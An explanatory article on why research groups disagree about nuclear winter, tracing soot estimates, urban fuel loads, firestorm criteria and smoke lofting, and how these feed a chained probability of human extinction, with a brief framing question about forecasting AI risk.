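# How disputed nuclear winter models shape extinction estimates, and what this teaches about forecasting AI risk

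## How does a model of smoke become a probability of human extinction?

Nuclear winter is a long period of darkness and cold that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. The smoke contains soot, or black carbon, which consists of light-absorbing particles that form when fuel burns incompletely. Enough soot in the upper atmosphere would absorb sunlight before it reached the ground, cooling the surface far beyond the countries at war, possibly for years. The review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) places this cooling at the centre of the most credible scenarios in which a nuclear war becomes a global catastrophe.

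Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has studied nuclear winter since the early 1980s, writes in *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the abstract of a Stanford University lecture, that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range "from none to Earth's population".

### The causal chain

The chain starts with a war in which warheads explode over cities or nearby military and industrial targets. A flash of heat from each explosion ignites flammable material within range. The blast then ruptures gas lines and starts more fires, though rubble from collapsed buildings can smother flames. Where there is plenty of fuel and little wind, the fires may merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and drives it upward in one strong column.

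The amount of soot a fire produces, measured in teragrams (Tg, or millions of tonnes), depends on the area burned, the fuel load, and the share of the burnt mass that becomes soot. The fuel load is the mass of burnable material per unit of ground area, given in grams per square centimetre. The soot then has to rise, a process called lofting. The fire's heat carries it up, water condensing in the column releases more heat, and sunlight later warms the dark particles and the air around them, so they climb further. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a literature review from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describes sunlight's role as still poorly understood.

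The later steps depend on how high the smoke rises. In the lower atmosphere, or troposphere, rain washes smoke out within days or weeks. In the stratosphere above it, air grows warmer with height, which suppresses vertical mixing, and there is no rain to wash the smoke out (Vilhelmsson and Baum, *Public health and nuclear winter*, 2023). Soot that reaches the stratosphere stays there for years, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), and in that time it spreads around the globe. A few kilometres of altitude can therefore determine whether the same mass of soot darkens the sky for a few weeks or spoils several harvests in a row.

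If smoke in the stratosphere reduced light, warmth and rain on the ground, harvests would shrink. Carl Sagan, an astronomer who took part in the early research, wrote in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) that a drop of 12 to 15°C would by itself eliminate wheat and corn production in the United States, and that the country's cities held about one week's supply of food. Countries that rely on imported grain would go hungry even if their own weather stayed normal. Famine on that scale could bring down the institutions that distribute food, fuel and medicine. If the collapse were severe and long enough, the last groups of survivors might die out.

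### The papers of 1982 and 1983

For a long time, most experts thought climate effects would be a minor part of the harm from nuclear war. In 1975, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences compared the dust and smoke from a war to those from a large volcanic eruption, and expected the effects to stay within the climate's normal variability. The historian Spencer Weart describes how that view lost support in the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022). Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric scientist, had recently sampled smoke from burning forests in Brazil. When he read the 1975 assessment, he worried that the panel had concentrated on dust and had not fully accounted for smoke.

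Crutzen and the American chemist John Birks published their own analysis in 1982. They considered mainly forest fires, and *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) summarizes their result as very dense but short-lived palls of smoke. Weart credits Crutzen with the idea of a "frozen twilight", but Scouras and colleagues note that he and Birks did not try to predict surface temperatures. Crutzen and Birks nevertheless expected famine and disease among nearly all survivors.

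Five American scientists supplied that figure a year later in the journal *Science*: Richard Turco, Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, still known in the field by their initials, TTAPS. Turco had helped to develop a computer model of a haze-filled atmosphere while working on the extinction of the dinosaurs. Toon and Pollack had studied how a dust storm cooled Mars, then worked with Sagan on volcanic haze. *Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983) found that in many simulated wars of several thousand megatons (a megaton equals the energy of a million tonnes of TNT), average light could fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. It also found that even 100 megatons over major city centres could bring months of frost. Turco coined the name "nuclear winter", according to a Physics Today report at the time, *Atmospheric calculations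 suggest a nuclear winter*.

Sagan's article lists some of the inputs, and with them a reader can redo the first part of the calculation. In the main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, the smoke from cities is a product of burnt area, fuel consumed per unit of area, and the fraction that rises as smoke:

- Inner cities: 12,000 km² × 10 g/cm² × 1.1% ≈ 13 Tg
- Suburbs: 230,000 km² × 1.5 g/cm² × 3.6% ≈ 124 Tg

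Nine-tenths of this smoke comes from the suburbs, where fuel is thin but the area is huge. In the 100-megaton war, only inner cities burn, and the paper sets their smoke fraction at 3.3 per cent instead of 1.1. That choice triples the smoke and directly affects the paper's most startling claim, that quite a small war could cause a nuclear winter.

The model behind these results simulated a single column of air, in which smoke could move up and down but not sideways. Sagan acknowledged this limit and estimated that including winds might reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent, for instance from 40°C to 30°C. He also named effects the team had left out that would prolong the darkness.

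Human extinction entered the discussion in the same year. In April 1983, 40 biologists met to assess how such a climate would affect living things, and Sagan quotes their summary: "the possibility of the extinction of Homo sapiens cannot be excluded". They gave no probability, and their statement is consistent with a chance of one in ten or one in ten million.

### From a chain to a number

Anyone who wants to replace that sentence with a number must first decide whether to estimate the probability of human extinction or of existential catastrophe. Human extinction means that no people are left. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins take the standard definition of existential catastrophe from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which roughly covers human extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If a few million people survived but their descendants never rebuilt anything like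 a civilisation, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. A war that killed billions would be neither if the survivors recovered over some centuries. The probability of existential catastrophe can therefore never be lower than the probability of extinction, and a writer who swaps the terms may change the estimate without noticing.

Sagan was concerned with extinction in particular because it would prevent future generations from being born. He estimated that if the population stayed at its 1983 size and the species lasted another ten million years, some 500 trillion people were still to be born. By that count, extinction would be about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions.

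With the end point fixed, the causal chain turns into a product of conditional probabilities:

P(E) = P(W) × P(S | W) × P(C | S) × P(F | C) × P(E | F)

The upright bar means "given that", and each condition includes all the earlier ones. The letters stand for these events:

- W: within a stated period, say a century, a nuclear war sets many cities on fire.
- S: more than a stated mass of soot reaches the stratosphere.
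- C: the cooling and dimming ruin harvests over most of the world for several years.
- F: famine kills most of humanity, and organised society collapses.
- E: the remaining survivors die out.

The formula covers only extinction by this route. An analyst who also worries about fallout or a pandemic among weakened survivors has to add those routes.

A climate model estimates how far the temperature would fall given a certain amount of soot at a certain height, but by itself it supplies none of these factors. *Science* published the first such estimates in 1983, and the practice has changed little. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), for example, rests on simulations that start from 5 Tg of soot for a war between India and Pakistan and 150 Tg for one between the United States and Russia. Those simulations don't estimate how probable 150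 Tg is. To get a probability, an analyst has to assign probabilities to the possible wars, fuel loads and smoke heights, and estimate what share of the combinations would ruin harvests. The analyst also has to assign probabilities to the human consequences, which have been modelled much less. The chain that Scouras and colleagues draw stops at the climate and leaves society out.

A tenfold error in any of the five factors changes their product tenfold. With invented values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01, the product is 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. If the soot factor, P(S | W), is really 0.05 instead of 0.5, the product drops to 1 in 200,000. If the soot factor is right but the last factor, P(E | F), should be 0.1, the product rises to 1 in 2,000.

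Only the small factors can be too low by a large multiple. If a probability is estimated at 0.5, the true value can be at most twice as high, because no probability exceeds 1, but if it is estimated at 0.01, the true value could be up to 100 times as high.

The same arithmetic shows how much each factor contributes to a disagreement. Suppose one analyst puts the soot factor at 0.5 and the last factor at 0.1, while another puts them at 0.05 and 0.01, and they agree on everything else. Their estimates, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200,000, differ by a factor of 100. Each disputed factor contributes a tenfold difference, which is half the gap on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add. If the analysts came to agree about soot, their estimates would still differ tenfold.

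### Doubts about inputs and doubts about models

A tenfold error in a physical quantity, such as the fuel load of a city, does not necessarily change the extinction probability tenfold, because physical quantities enter the formula only indirectly. Sagan described a rough threshold, around 100 Tg of smoke in the troposphere, below which the climate would hardly react and above which the effects would worsen quickly. Near such a threshold, a modest error in the fuel load could move P(C | S) or P(S | W) from close to zero to close to one, while far from it a large error might change nothing. The fuel load also has two effects, since a denser city yields more smoke and burns more fiercely, which sends the plume higher.

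Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of an input when everyone accepts the form of the model. The 1983 smoke fractions are an example. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model itself, such as which processes it includes. Modeling the atmosphere as a single column of air was a structural weakness that a better figure for smoke could not have fixed. If a team varies only its inputs, the range it publishes will leave out its doubts about the model.

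Sensitivity analysis means varying a model's inputs to see which ones change its output most. The TTAPS team did some of this when they ran "nominal" cases, with the parameter values they thought most probable, alongside "severe" cases, with worse but still plausible values. Scouras and colleagues still list sensitivity studies among the work the field needs.

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change at least one side's estimate in a dispute. An input can strongly affect the result without being a crux if both sides agree on its value. A crux also doesn't have to be a parameter. For example, one possible crux is whether a modern city would burn as a firestorm at all, which is partly a question about what a fire model should include.

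The present dispute is mainly between two research groups. The Rutgers–Colorado group (Robock, Toon, Mills, Bardeen, Xia and colleagues) finds severe cooling, while Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory find little cooling from a regional war. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) reports broad agreement in the literature that large amounts of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagreement over whether that much soot would get there.

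This makes soot the obvious candidate to explain the spread in extinction estimates, but that is not yet established, because the formula has two factors after the cooling and a climate model can't estimate either. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, whichever group is right about the smoke. Two questions remain open: which factors account for the disagreement, and whether estimates of catastrophe from artificial intelligence, where there is no atmosphere to model, also depend on a few factors that someone could name and test.

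## Why do research groups disagree about how much soot burning cities would produce?

Before a climate model can simulate a nuclear winter, someone has to supply its source term, meaning the amount, height and composition of the smoke at the start. This is where the Rutgers–Colorado and Los Alamos groups part company. A single multiplication gives the amount of soot:

soot = number of fires × area of each fire × fuel load × fraction burned × soot per unit of fuel × fraction not rained out

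The National Academies use a version of this formula to compare studies of nuclear war. They trace it to a 1980 method that Crutzen helped devise for estimating pollution from burning vegetation. Their version counts only soot, whereas the 1983 calculations counted all smoke. The Academies estimate that soot made up about 30 per cent of that smoke. The rest was mostly organic carbon, which tends to reflect sunlight instead of absorbing it.

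### One hundred small bombs

The figure of 5 Tg that runs through the whole debate goes back to Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007), in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*. In the version that later studies adopted, India and Pakistan each explode 50 weapons of 15 kilotons, about the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, over densely populated districts. Each weapon burns 13 km², as at Hiroshima, and all the fuel in that area is consumed. A kilogram of fuel yields about 20 grams of soot, and rain set off by the fire itself removes 20 per cent of it. An average fuel load of 24 g/cm² then gives the familiar result:

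- Fuel burned: 100 × 13 km² × 24 g/cm² ≈ 312 Tg
- Soot emitted: 312 Tg × 0.02 ≈ 6.25 Tg
- Soot left after rain: 6.25 Tg × 0.8 = 5 Tg

The 24 in the first line is calculated backwards from 5 Tg. The paper's own averages are higher, at 35 g/cm² for Indian targets and 28 for Pakistani ones, and give 6.6 Tg of soot after rain removes some of it. Toon and colleagues also suspected that cities in developing countries have only a third to a half as much burnable material per person as rich countries, but they left that correction out of their country figures. Halving the fuel would reduce the total to 3.3 Tg. Later climate studies used 5 Tg, a round number between the two.

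Toon and colleagues found very little direct work on fuel in Indian or Pakistani cities, so they inferred it from population. They used an estimate that the developed world contained about 11,400 Tg of burnable material around 1980, including timber, oil products, plastics and asphalt roofing, or roughly 11 tonnes for each of its 1.1 billion people. At that rate, each additional person per square kilometre adds 0.0011 g/cm² to the fuel load, so a district with 20,000 people per square kilometre holds 22 g/cm².

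The rule roughly fits the few places where someone had estimated the amount of fuel. For San Jose in California, with 1,370 people per square kilometre, it gives 1.5 g/cm², while a survey of buildings found 0.94 g/cm², or perhaps 1.34 g/cm² if the fuels it left out are included. The part of Hamburg that burned in 1943 had about 20,000 people per square kilometre, and published estimates of its fuel range from 12 to 47 g/cm².

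But the rule also implies that an Indian target holds about three times as much fuel per unit area as an American one (35 against 12 g/cm²), only because more people live on each square kilometre. Fuel probably doesn't rise in proportion to population density. The National Academies cite a study of Washington, D.C., in which fuel per person ranged from 3.2 to 37.9 tonnes across ten kinds of land use.

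Michael MacCracken, a climate scientist, raised similar doubts when he reviewed the manuscript that made the estimate. He pointed out that buildings in the dry Middle East are mainly concrete and adobe, and that large earthquakes there don't set cities on fire. He thought the fuel numbers "just seem very high". Toon (2007) replied in an *Interactive comment* on the paper, agreeing that the field needed more information. But he argued that the fuel in such cities is in the contents of buildings, not their walls, and that surveys of Indian offices had found about as much fuel per floor as surveys of British ones.

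The published paper describes two of its assumptions as upper limits: that everything burns, and that rain removes only a fifth of the soot. Toon and colleagues still expected fuel and smoke to matter less than the choice of war scenario. That may be right for the forecast as a whole, since nobody knows how many weapons a war would involve. But once both research groups used the same hypothetical war, their remaining disagreement was about fuel and smoke.

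### The same climate model, with and without a fire

Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, started with 5 Tg of soot already in the air over India and Pakistan, between roughly 9 and 13.5 km up, and did not simulate the fires. The retired meteorologist Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, traces that choice of height to simulations of the Hamburg fire and of a large Canadian forest fire. Mills and colleagues then ran the Community Earth System Model, a global climate model with an interactive ocean, land surface and sea ice. In the simulation, average surface temperatures fell to their lowest in a thousand years, frosts shortened growing seasons by 10 to 40 days a year for five years, and populated regions lost 20 to 50 per cent of their ozone.

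Four years later, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, used the same war scenario and climate model but calculated the smoke from a simulated fire. In the set-up Hess describes, a 15-kiloton bomb explodes about 324 metres above the ground, and the heat ignites fuel at 400,000 points within a 10 by 10 km square. Two linked programs, HIGRAD for air movement and FIRETEC for burning, then simulate 40 minutes of fire.

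The square was a suburb of Atlanta, Georgia. The team chose it because they had data on its buildings and vegetation and, as employees of a nuclear weapons laboratory, were reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target. They simulated the fire with and without rubble. In the rubble version, collapsed buildings starved the centre of oxygen, and it smouldered inside a burning ring. The fire burned more fiercely without rubble, and the team used that version as their worst case. They assumed dry, stable air, so no cloud formed in the plume. They didn't model the chemistry that turns fuel into soot, and counted all the burned carbon as soot, which can only overstate the amount.

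One hundred such fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, not far from the 5 Tg of Mills and colleagues, but the soot reached very different heights. Most of the soot in the Los Alamos model stayed below 9 km, and rain removed 78 per cent of that portion within two months. The effect on global temperature was small and stopped being statistically detectable within five years.

Reisner and colleagues also simulated 5 Tg of soot at 9 to 13 km, as the earlier studies had done, and got a similar effect on temperature and rainfall. This supports Ross's reading of the literature, that the dispute is about whether the soot would get that high.

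| Input or result | Toon and colleagues, Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fires | 100 | 100 |
| Area | 13 km² burned per weapon | fire simulated within 100 km² |
| Fuel load | about 24 g/cm² (implied by 5 Tg) | below 1 g/cm² |
| Fraction burned | all | calculated by the fire model |
| Soot per kilogram of fuel | 20 g | 1,000 g, in effect |
| Soot removed by rain in the plume | 20 per cent | none modelled |
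| Soot passed to the climate model | 5 Tg | about 3.7 Tg |
| Starting height | 9 to 13.5 km | mostly below 9 km |

The similar totals in the table are close to a coincidence. The National Academies calculate that counting all burned carbon as soot is equivalent to 1,000 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, fifty times the value that Toon and colleagues used. That would mean all one hundred Los Alamos fires burned only about 4 Tg of fuel, compared with 312 Tg in the other calculation. The roughly eightyfold difference in fuel and the fiftyfold difference in soot per kilogram nearly cancel. At 20 grams per kilogram, the Los Alamos fires would have produced about 0.07 Tg of soot, too little to matter for the climate however high it rose.

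### The exchange of 2019

In a 2019 comment on the Los Alamos study, Alan Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected mainly that the team had simulated a fire in the wrong kind of place. By their calculation, as Hess reports it, the Atlanta suburb held 0.14 g/cm² of fuel in the 13 km² around the explosion and 0.91 g/cm² across the whole square. The usual threshold for a firestorm is 4 g/cm². Each of the hundred South Asian targets in the earlier studies had over ten times as much fuel as the suburb.

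The Los Alamos team responded with new simulations in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (Reisner, Koo and colleagues, 2019). With 4 g/cm² of fuel, the simulated fire produced roughly twice as much soot as the original run. With 72 g/cm², near the top of the range Toon and colleagues calculated for individual targets in India and Pakistan, it produced only about six times as much. The team argued that a very intense fire uses up oxygen faster than the surrounding air can replace it, so adding fuel produces less and less extra soot.

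Given this result, the two groups would have disagreed about soot even if they had agreed on the fuel load, because their models differ in form. Toon and colleagues set the fraction burned in the soot equation to one whatever the fuel load, so 72 times the fuel gives 72 times the soot. With their other inputs, 72 g/cm² would yield nearly 19 Tg before rain removed any. The Los Alamos fires, converted at the same 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel burned, would yield less than 0.5 Tg.

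Robock and his co-authors objected that the simulation covered only 40 minutes, while the great urban fires of the Second World War lasted for hours. The reply was that thin fuels such as paper burn first and supply most of the soot that could reach the upper atmosphere, while thick fuels such as furniture smoulder later and send up less. That may be true of a weak fire, but a firestorm keeps drawing in fresh air, and a short simulation can't show how much of the fuel that lacked oxygen in the first hour would burn in the third.

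The Los Alamos team disputed one objection about the weather and partly accepted another. The comment objected that the surface winds were too strong for a firestorm, but the team put them at 2.4 metres per second, below the usual limit of 3.6. The team agreed that more research was needed on the heat released by condensing water, which its model left out by using dry air, but noted that rain from the same clouds might remove more soot than the 20 per cent the other group assumes.

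They also conceded that their fire had not been a firestorm, although the abstract of the 2018 paper had called it one. They argued that this mattered little because they considered a firestorm unlikely in the dense concrete cities of India and Pakistan. They added that, judging by measurements of burning vegetation, they had overstated the amount of soot by a factor of 10 to 100. This is a strong argument against the suspicion that the study was rigged to give little soot. It doesn't resolve the complaint about height, because smoke from a weak fire rises only to a low altitude, however much soot it contains.

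Neither side had simulated a fire lasting several hours, in moist air, in an actual South Asian city centre. Hess reports that Reisner's group was adding soot chemistry and cloud formation to its model, and that its later simulations of 100-kiloton explosions over Los Angeles and Chicago still produced no firestorm. Brown, Mendoza and colleagues, a team from Sandia National Laboratories and Los Alamos that includes Reisner, describe a second fire model, SIERRA/Fuego. Researchers have tested it against various laboratory fires, and it can be extended to fires kilometres across. A second model would help show whether soot levels off at high fuel loads in real fires or only in FIRETEC.

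### Why Hiroshima burned as it did and Nagasaki did not

The alternative to a firestorm is a conflagration, a fire whose front moves with the wind. The criteria for a firestorm that both groups cite come from studies of the Second World War:

- at least 4 g/cm² of fuel
- at least half the structures on fire at the same time
- wind below 3.6 metres per second
- a burning area of at least 1.3 km²

An unstable atmosphere, in which warm air rises easily, makes a firestorm more likely. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, available on Atomic Archive, gives the same fuel threshold in pounds per square foot and puts a typical American suburb at a quarter of it. That agrees with the 0.91 g/cm² for Atlanta. Reisner and colleagues therefore described their suburb realistically, but it may not represent denser parts of a city.

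The evidence for the minimum fuel load needed for a firestorm is weak. According to the National Academies, a 1965 study estimated Hiroshima's fuel load at 3.9 g/cm², and this became the minimum because Hiroshima had the least fuel of the cities considered. Toon and colleagues assumed 16 g/cm² when they estimated the heat of the same fire. If the higher figure is right, nobody has observed a firestorm near 4 g/cm², and the true minimum could be well above that. The minimum could also be below 4 g/cm², because a firestorm might be possible with less fuel than in any known case.

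The bomb exploded over Hiroshima at about 8:15 a.m. Fires were widespread within half an hour, and a firestorm with violent winds lasted from about 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. The city was largely wooden, and broken gas lines and other damage started many fires in addition to those lit by the flash. Toon and colleagues estimate that the burning city released more than a thousand times as much heat as the explosion, so the fire would have determined how high the smoke rose.

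Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the only cities that nuclear weapons have set on fire, and only Hiroshima had a firestorm. Hess says this was probably because of Nagasaki's uneven terrain. Hills shield what is behind them from the flash, so fewer buildings catch fire at the same moment over one continuous area. Hamburg and Dresden also had firestorms, but conventional incendiary bombs started them without flattening the city centre first. Those fires are better evidence of how dense old cities burn than of how a nuclear blast affects the fuel.

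### What concrete changes

The furniture, paper and plastics inside a concrete building can burn even though its walls don't. Fire engineers have measured the combustible material in buildings room by room, and the National Academies list the results. Homes in the Indian city of Kanpur held an average of 3.0 grams per square centimeter of floor, more than half of it in the permanent structure. Offices there averaged 1.9 grams, and offices in Islamabad 3.2.

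These figures are per unit of floor area. Multiplying them by the number of storeys and the share of ground covered by buildings gives the fuel load of a district. Five-storey housing like that in Kanpur, covering 40 per cent of the ground, would come to 3.0 × 5 × 0.4 = 6 g/cm². The same housing would need to be 23 to 29 storeys high to reach the 28 to 35 g/cm² that Toon and colleagues inferred for South Asian targets. This calculation leaves out vehicles, shop stock and fuel depots, so the fuel load of a commercial centre could be much higher. Even so, a dense South Asian district appears to lie above the firestorm threshold and far above suburban Atlanta, but well below the population-based estimate.

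The blast's effect on fires is also uncertain. Rubble may reduce early fire activity by 30 to 40 per cent in some cases, according to an older handbook that the Academies cite, but its effect on later burning is unknown. The Los Alamos team contends that concrete buildings would collapse easily and smother their own contents. The damage figures in the Academies' report only partly support that claim. Wood-framed buildings collapse at a blast pressure of a little over 34 kilopascals, while reinforced concrete suffers severe damage only at 41 to 62 kilopascals. Windows break at less than 2 kilopascals. In the outer part of the burned area, many concrete buildings might therefore stay upright with their windows gone and their contents exposed, which would make fires more likely.

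The Academies think it unlikely that every detonation would produce a mass fire, although many climate studies assume this. The Academies know of no climate study that has applied the firestorm criteria city by city. Researchers could do this now, at least roughly, with existing building maps and wind records.

### How much soot comes from a kilogram of city?

Soot per kilogram of fuel has received less attention than the fuel load, though measurements, gathered in the Academies' 2025 report, have improved since the 1980s. Forest fires emit about 0.5 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel. For burning buildings, the compilation that the Academies use gives a recommended value of 7.68 grams. Toon and colleagues use 20 grams, which is 2.6 times the value for buildings and about forty times the value for forests.

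Their higher value depends heavily on a small part of the fuel. Wood makes up 83 per cent of the mass in their inventory but supplies only about 40 per cent of the soot. The rest comes from oil products, plastics and asphalt roofing, which produce much more soot per kilogram. Measurements above burning oil from the *Deepwater Horizon* spill gave 39 and 53 grams of soot per kilogram of oil. A target with a refinery or a large fuel depot could therefore produce more than 20 grams per kilogram of fuel, while a residential district might stay well below that. The Academies call the values for urban fires highly uncertain, and the figure for buildings is based mainly on experiments in enclosed spaces, where results varied widely with fuel and ventilation.

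Changing only the soot yield, to 7.68 grams per kilogram of fuel, lowers the total for one hundred weapons from 5 Tg to 1.9 Tg. A still lower estimate would also reduce the fuel load to the firestorm threshold of 4 g/cm² and assume that only half of it burns, as a later study by Toon's group assumed for conflagrations. The total is then 0.16 Tg. The unreduced figures for India and Pakistan gave 6.6 Tg, about forty times as much. On a logarithmic scale, fuel load accounts for a little over half of that gap, soot per kilogram for about a quarter, and the fraction burned for the rest.

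This sensitivity analysis is crude because it varies the inputs one at a time, as if they were independent, although a lower fuel load probably also makes the burning less complete. But it does show where measurements would help most. Surveying the fuel in a few dozen likely target districts would be ordinary work for fire engineers. Toon and colleagues asked for such surveys in 2007, and in 2025 the Academies still found urban fuel poorly characterised and recommended a research programme to map it.

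Better estimates of the mass of soot would not settle how high it rises. The Academies estimate that the world's vegetation fires produce between 1.9 and 3.9 Tg of soot a year, depending on the method. The two groups' totals for a hundred burning cities are of the same order, yet ordinary wildfire seasons do not cause a nuclear winter. Most wildfire smoke enters the lower atmosphere, in many places and over many months. In the model used by Mills and colleagues, all 5 Tg started out at once, at the height where airliners fly.

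## Does the soot reach the stratosphere, and how long does it stay?

Smoke rises because the fire heats the air carrying it, making that air lighter than the air around it. It stops rising when the two are equally warm and light. Mills and colleagues started their simulation with the soot already aloft, while the Los Alamos team simulated its rise, but only in dry air.

### How high heat alone can carry smoke

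Rising air expands as the pressure falls, and if no water condenses, the expansion cools it by about 10°C per kilometre. The surrounding atmosphere also gets colder with height, but only by about 6°C per kilometre. A plume that starts warmer than the surrounding air therefore loses about 4°C of that difference with every kilometre it climbs, so each extra degree at the start lets it rise about 250 metres further.

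In the tropics, the stratosphere begins at the tropopause, about 15 km up. Smoke that leaves the turbulent layer near the ground at 1 km must climb another 14 km, which requires a temperature excess of roughly 60°C (14 km × 4°C per km = 56°C).

Real plumes need more than that, because they pull in cool air from the sides. A wide plume dilutes more slowly than a narrow one. In a standard approximation, the excess temperature fades over a mixing length L of about five times the fire's radius. With L in kilometres, the excess that a plume needs at 1 km is

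required excess = 4 × L × (e^(14/L) − 1)

- Fire with a radius of 10 km (L = 50): about 65°C
- Fire with a radius of 2 km, roughly the burned area of Hiroshima (L = 10): about 120°C
- Fire with a radius of 1 km (L = 5): about 300°C

In 2022, two atmospheric scientists compared these requirements with the plumes of simulated fires. A fire giving off 50 kilowatts per square metre warmed the air at 1 km by at most 25°C. Estimates for the Hiroshima and Hamburg fires are 20 and 70 kilowatts per square metre, respectively. Widening the fire did not make the plume hotter, because a wider fire draws in stronger winds along the ground, which carry heat away. The most favourable case they considered, a fire 10 km in radius giving off 100 kilowatts per square metre, would warm the air by about 32°C, half of what is required.

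### What moisture adds

Ordinary thunderstorms reach the tropopause with only a tenth or even a hundredth of a firestorm's excess temperature, because water vapour releases heat as it condenses. Moist air therefore cools more slowly as it rises and stays warmer than the surrounding air.

The two scientists then simulated a fire using the Los Alamos team's model atmosphere, where the tropopause is at 12 km. The fire had a radius of 2 km and gave off 40 kilowatts per square metre for an hour. In dry air, the smoke spread out at about 5 km, which broadly agrees with the Los Alamos result. At a relative humidity of 70 per cent, it rose to the tropopause. In further runs, any humidity above 50 per cent was enough for the smoke to reach that height, and the plume behaved much like a dry one only at 20 per cent or less. The scientists concluded that dry simulations are unsuitable for studying how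 high firestorm smoke rises, and that this casts doubt on the Los Alamos study. The National Academies also call moisture essential to any such simulation.

This is a serious problem for the 2018 result, but it doesn't show that smoke from that Atlanta suburb would have reached the stratosphere. The Los Alamos team had not published the heat output of its fire, so the later study reconstructed it by assuming that 0.91 g/cm² of fuel burned in about an hour. But that figure is the average for the whole simulated square, and Robock counted only 0.14 g/cm² in the area around the explosion. Burning at the same rate, that much fuel would release about 6 kilowatts per square metre instead of 40. The moist simulation is better read as a test of what a fire as hot as a wartime firestorm would do in that air.

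Moisture also brings rain, which can wash soot out of the plume. The two scientists' simulation did not include this effect. There is some reason to think much of the soot would survive the ascent. According to the National Academies, fresh soot repels water and so is slow to seed cloud droplets. It attracts water only after it has picked up coatings, which took about a day in one set of wildfire measurements, while a strong plume can reach its full height within an hour. But nobody has measured how rain removes soot from the fires of a nuclear explosion, and the 20 per cent loss that Toon and colleagues assumed is still a guess.

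### How much fuel the plume needs

In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020) simulated the familiar scenario of a war between India and Pakistan. The team worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which, like Los Alamos, designs nuclear weapons. They used a weather model to simulate individual plumes, then passed the smoke to a global climate model. When each fire burned 1 g/cm² of fuel, the soot was soon removed from the troposphere and had no effect on the global climate. When the fires burned 16 g/cm² and resembled the large urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface.

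The same pair of models can therefore produce either side's result, depending on the fuel load. The Atlanta suburb lies near the lower value, while the South Asian targets of Toon and colleagues lie above the higher one. Room-by-room surveys suggest 6 g/cm² for dense five-storey housing, which falls between the two values, where the outcome is much less clear. According to the National Academies, the climate effect in the Livermore simulations grew as hotter fires put more smoke into the upper troposphere.

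The Livermore team assumed the usual 5 Tg of soot, so its result is evidence about where soot goes, but not much evidence about how much a city produces. If one hundred fires of 13 km² each burned 16 g/cm² of fuel, 3.3 Tg of soot would remain under the soot yield and rain loss that Toon and colleagues used. With the same rain loss but the soot yield measured for buildings, 1.3 Tg would remain.

Weather can matter as much as fuel. In *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*, Stephanie Redfern and colleagues, including Toon and Bardeen, varied wind and humidity over a simulated wildfire. They used their model's densest fuel, heavy logging debris at 1.3 g/cm², and lit a circle 2 or 4 km in radius all at once. No firestorm formed, because the fuel inside the circle burned up in four to seven minutes and left a ring of weaker fire.

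Even so, some of the smoke went high. These are the results for the smaller fire after 90 minutes:

| Wind | Relative humidity | Smoke above 9 km | Smoke above 12 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0% | 15% | 1.3% |
| 2.5 m/s | 0% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 7.5 m/s | 0% | 0.01% | none |
| 2.5 m/s | 25% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 2.5 m/s | 75% | 31% | 7% |

A little moisture kept the smoke slightly lower because falling rain dragged some of it down, but high humidity more than tripled the share above 9 km. Studies that start with 5 Tg of soot at airliner height assume that 80 per cent of the soot from the fires gets that high. These simulations suggest that a fire too weak to be a firestorm would lift a much smaller share to that height, even on a humid day with little wind.

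Redfern and colleagues also checked whether their fire would run out of oxygen, which the Los Alamos team expects to limit very intense fires. Without fresh air, half an hour of burning would have reduced oxygen near the ground to just below the level that sustains a fire. But winds of up to 15 metres per second were blowing into the fire, and Redfern's team judged that enough to keep it going. Oxygen would be more likely to run short in a city centre with ten times the fuel.

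There are too few observations of burning cities to settle whether their soot reaches the stratosphere. By one estimate, the top of the Hamburg plume reached 9 to 12 km, but the height of the Hiroshima plume is uncertain.

### What wildfires show about sunlight

Smoke that a fire's heat lifts only partway to the stratosphere can climb the rest of the way by absorbing sunlight, which researchers call self-lofting. In climate simulations by Toon's group, smoke that started as much as 7 km below the tropopause eventually rose into the stratosphere.

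This effect was known mainly from models until August 2017, when forest fires in British Columbia produced a towering thundercloud of smoke. Sunlight heated the soot and lifted it further, and the smoke stayed in the upper atmosphere for eight months, according to AlterNet's *Study warns that even restricted nuclear war could escalate the climate crisis* (2019). The scientists who studied the plume said its rapid rise and spread gave new insight into how nuclear war might affect the climate, according to Eco-Business' *‘Small’ nuclear war could bring global cooling*.

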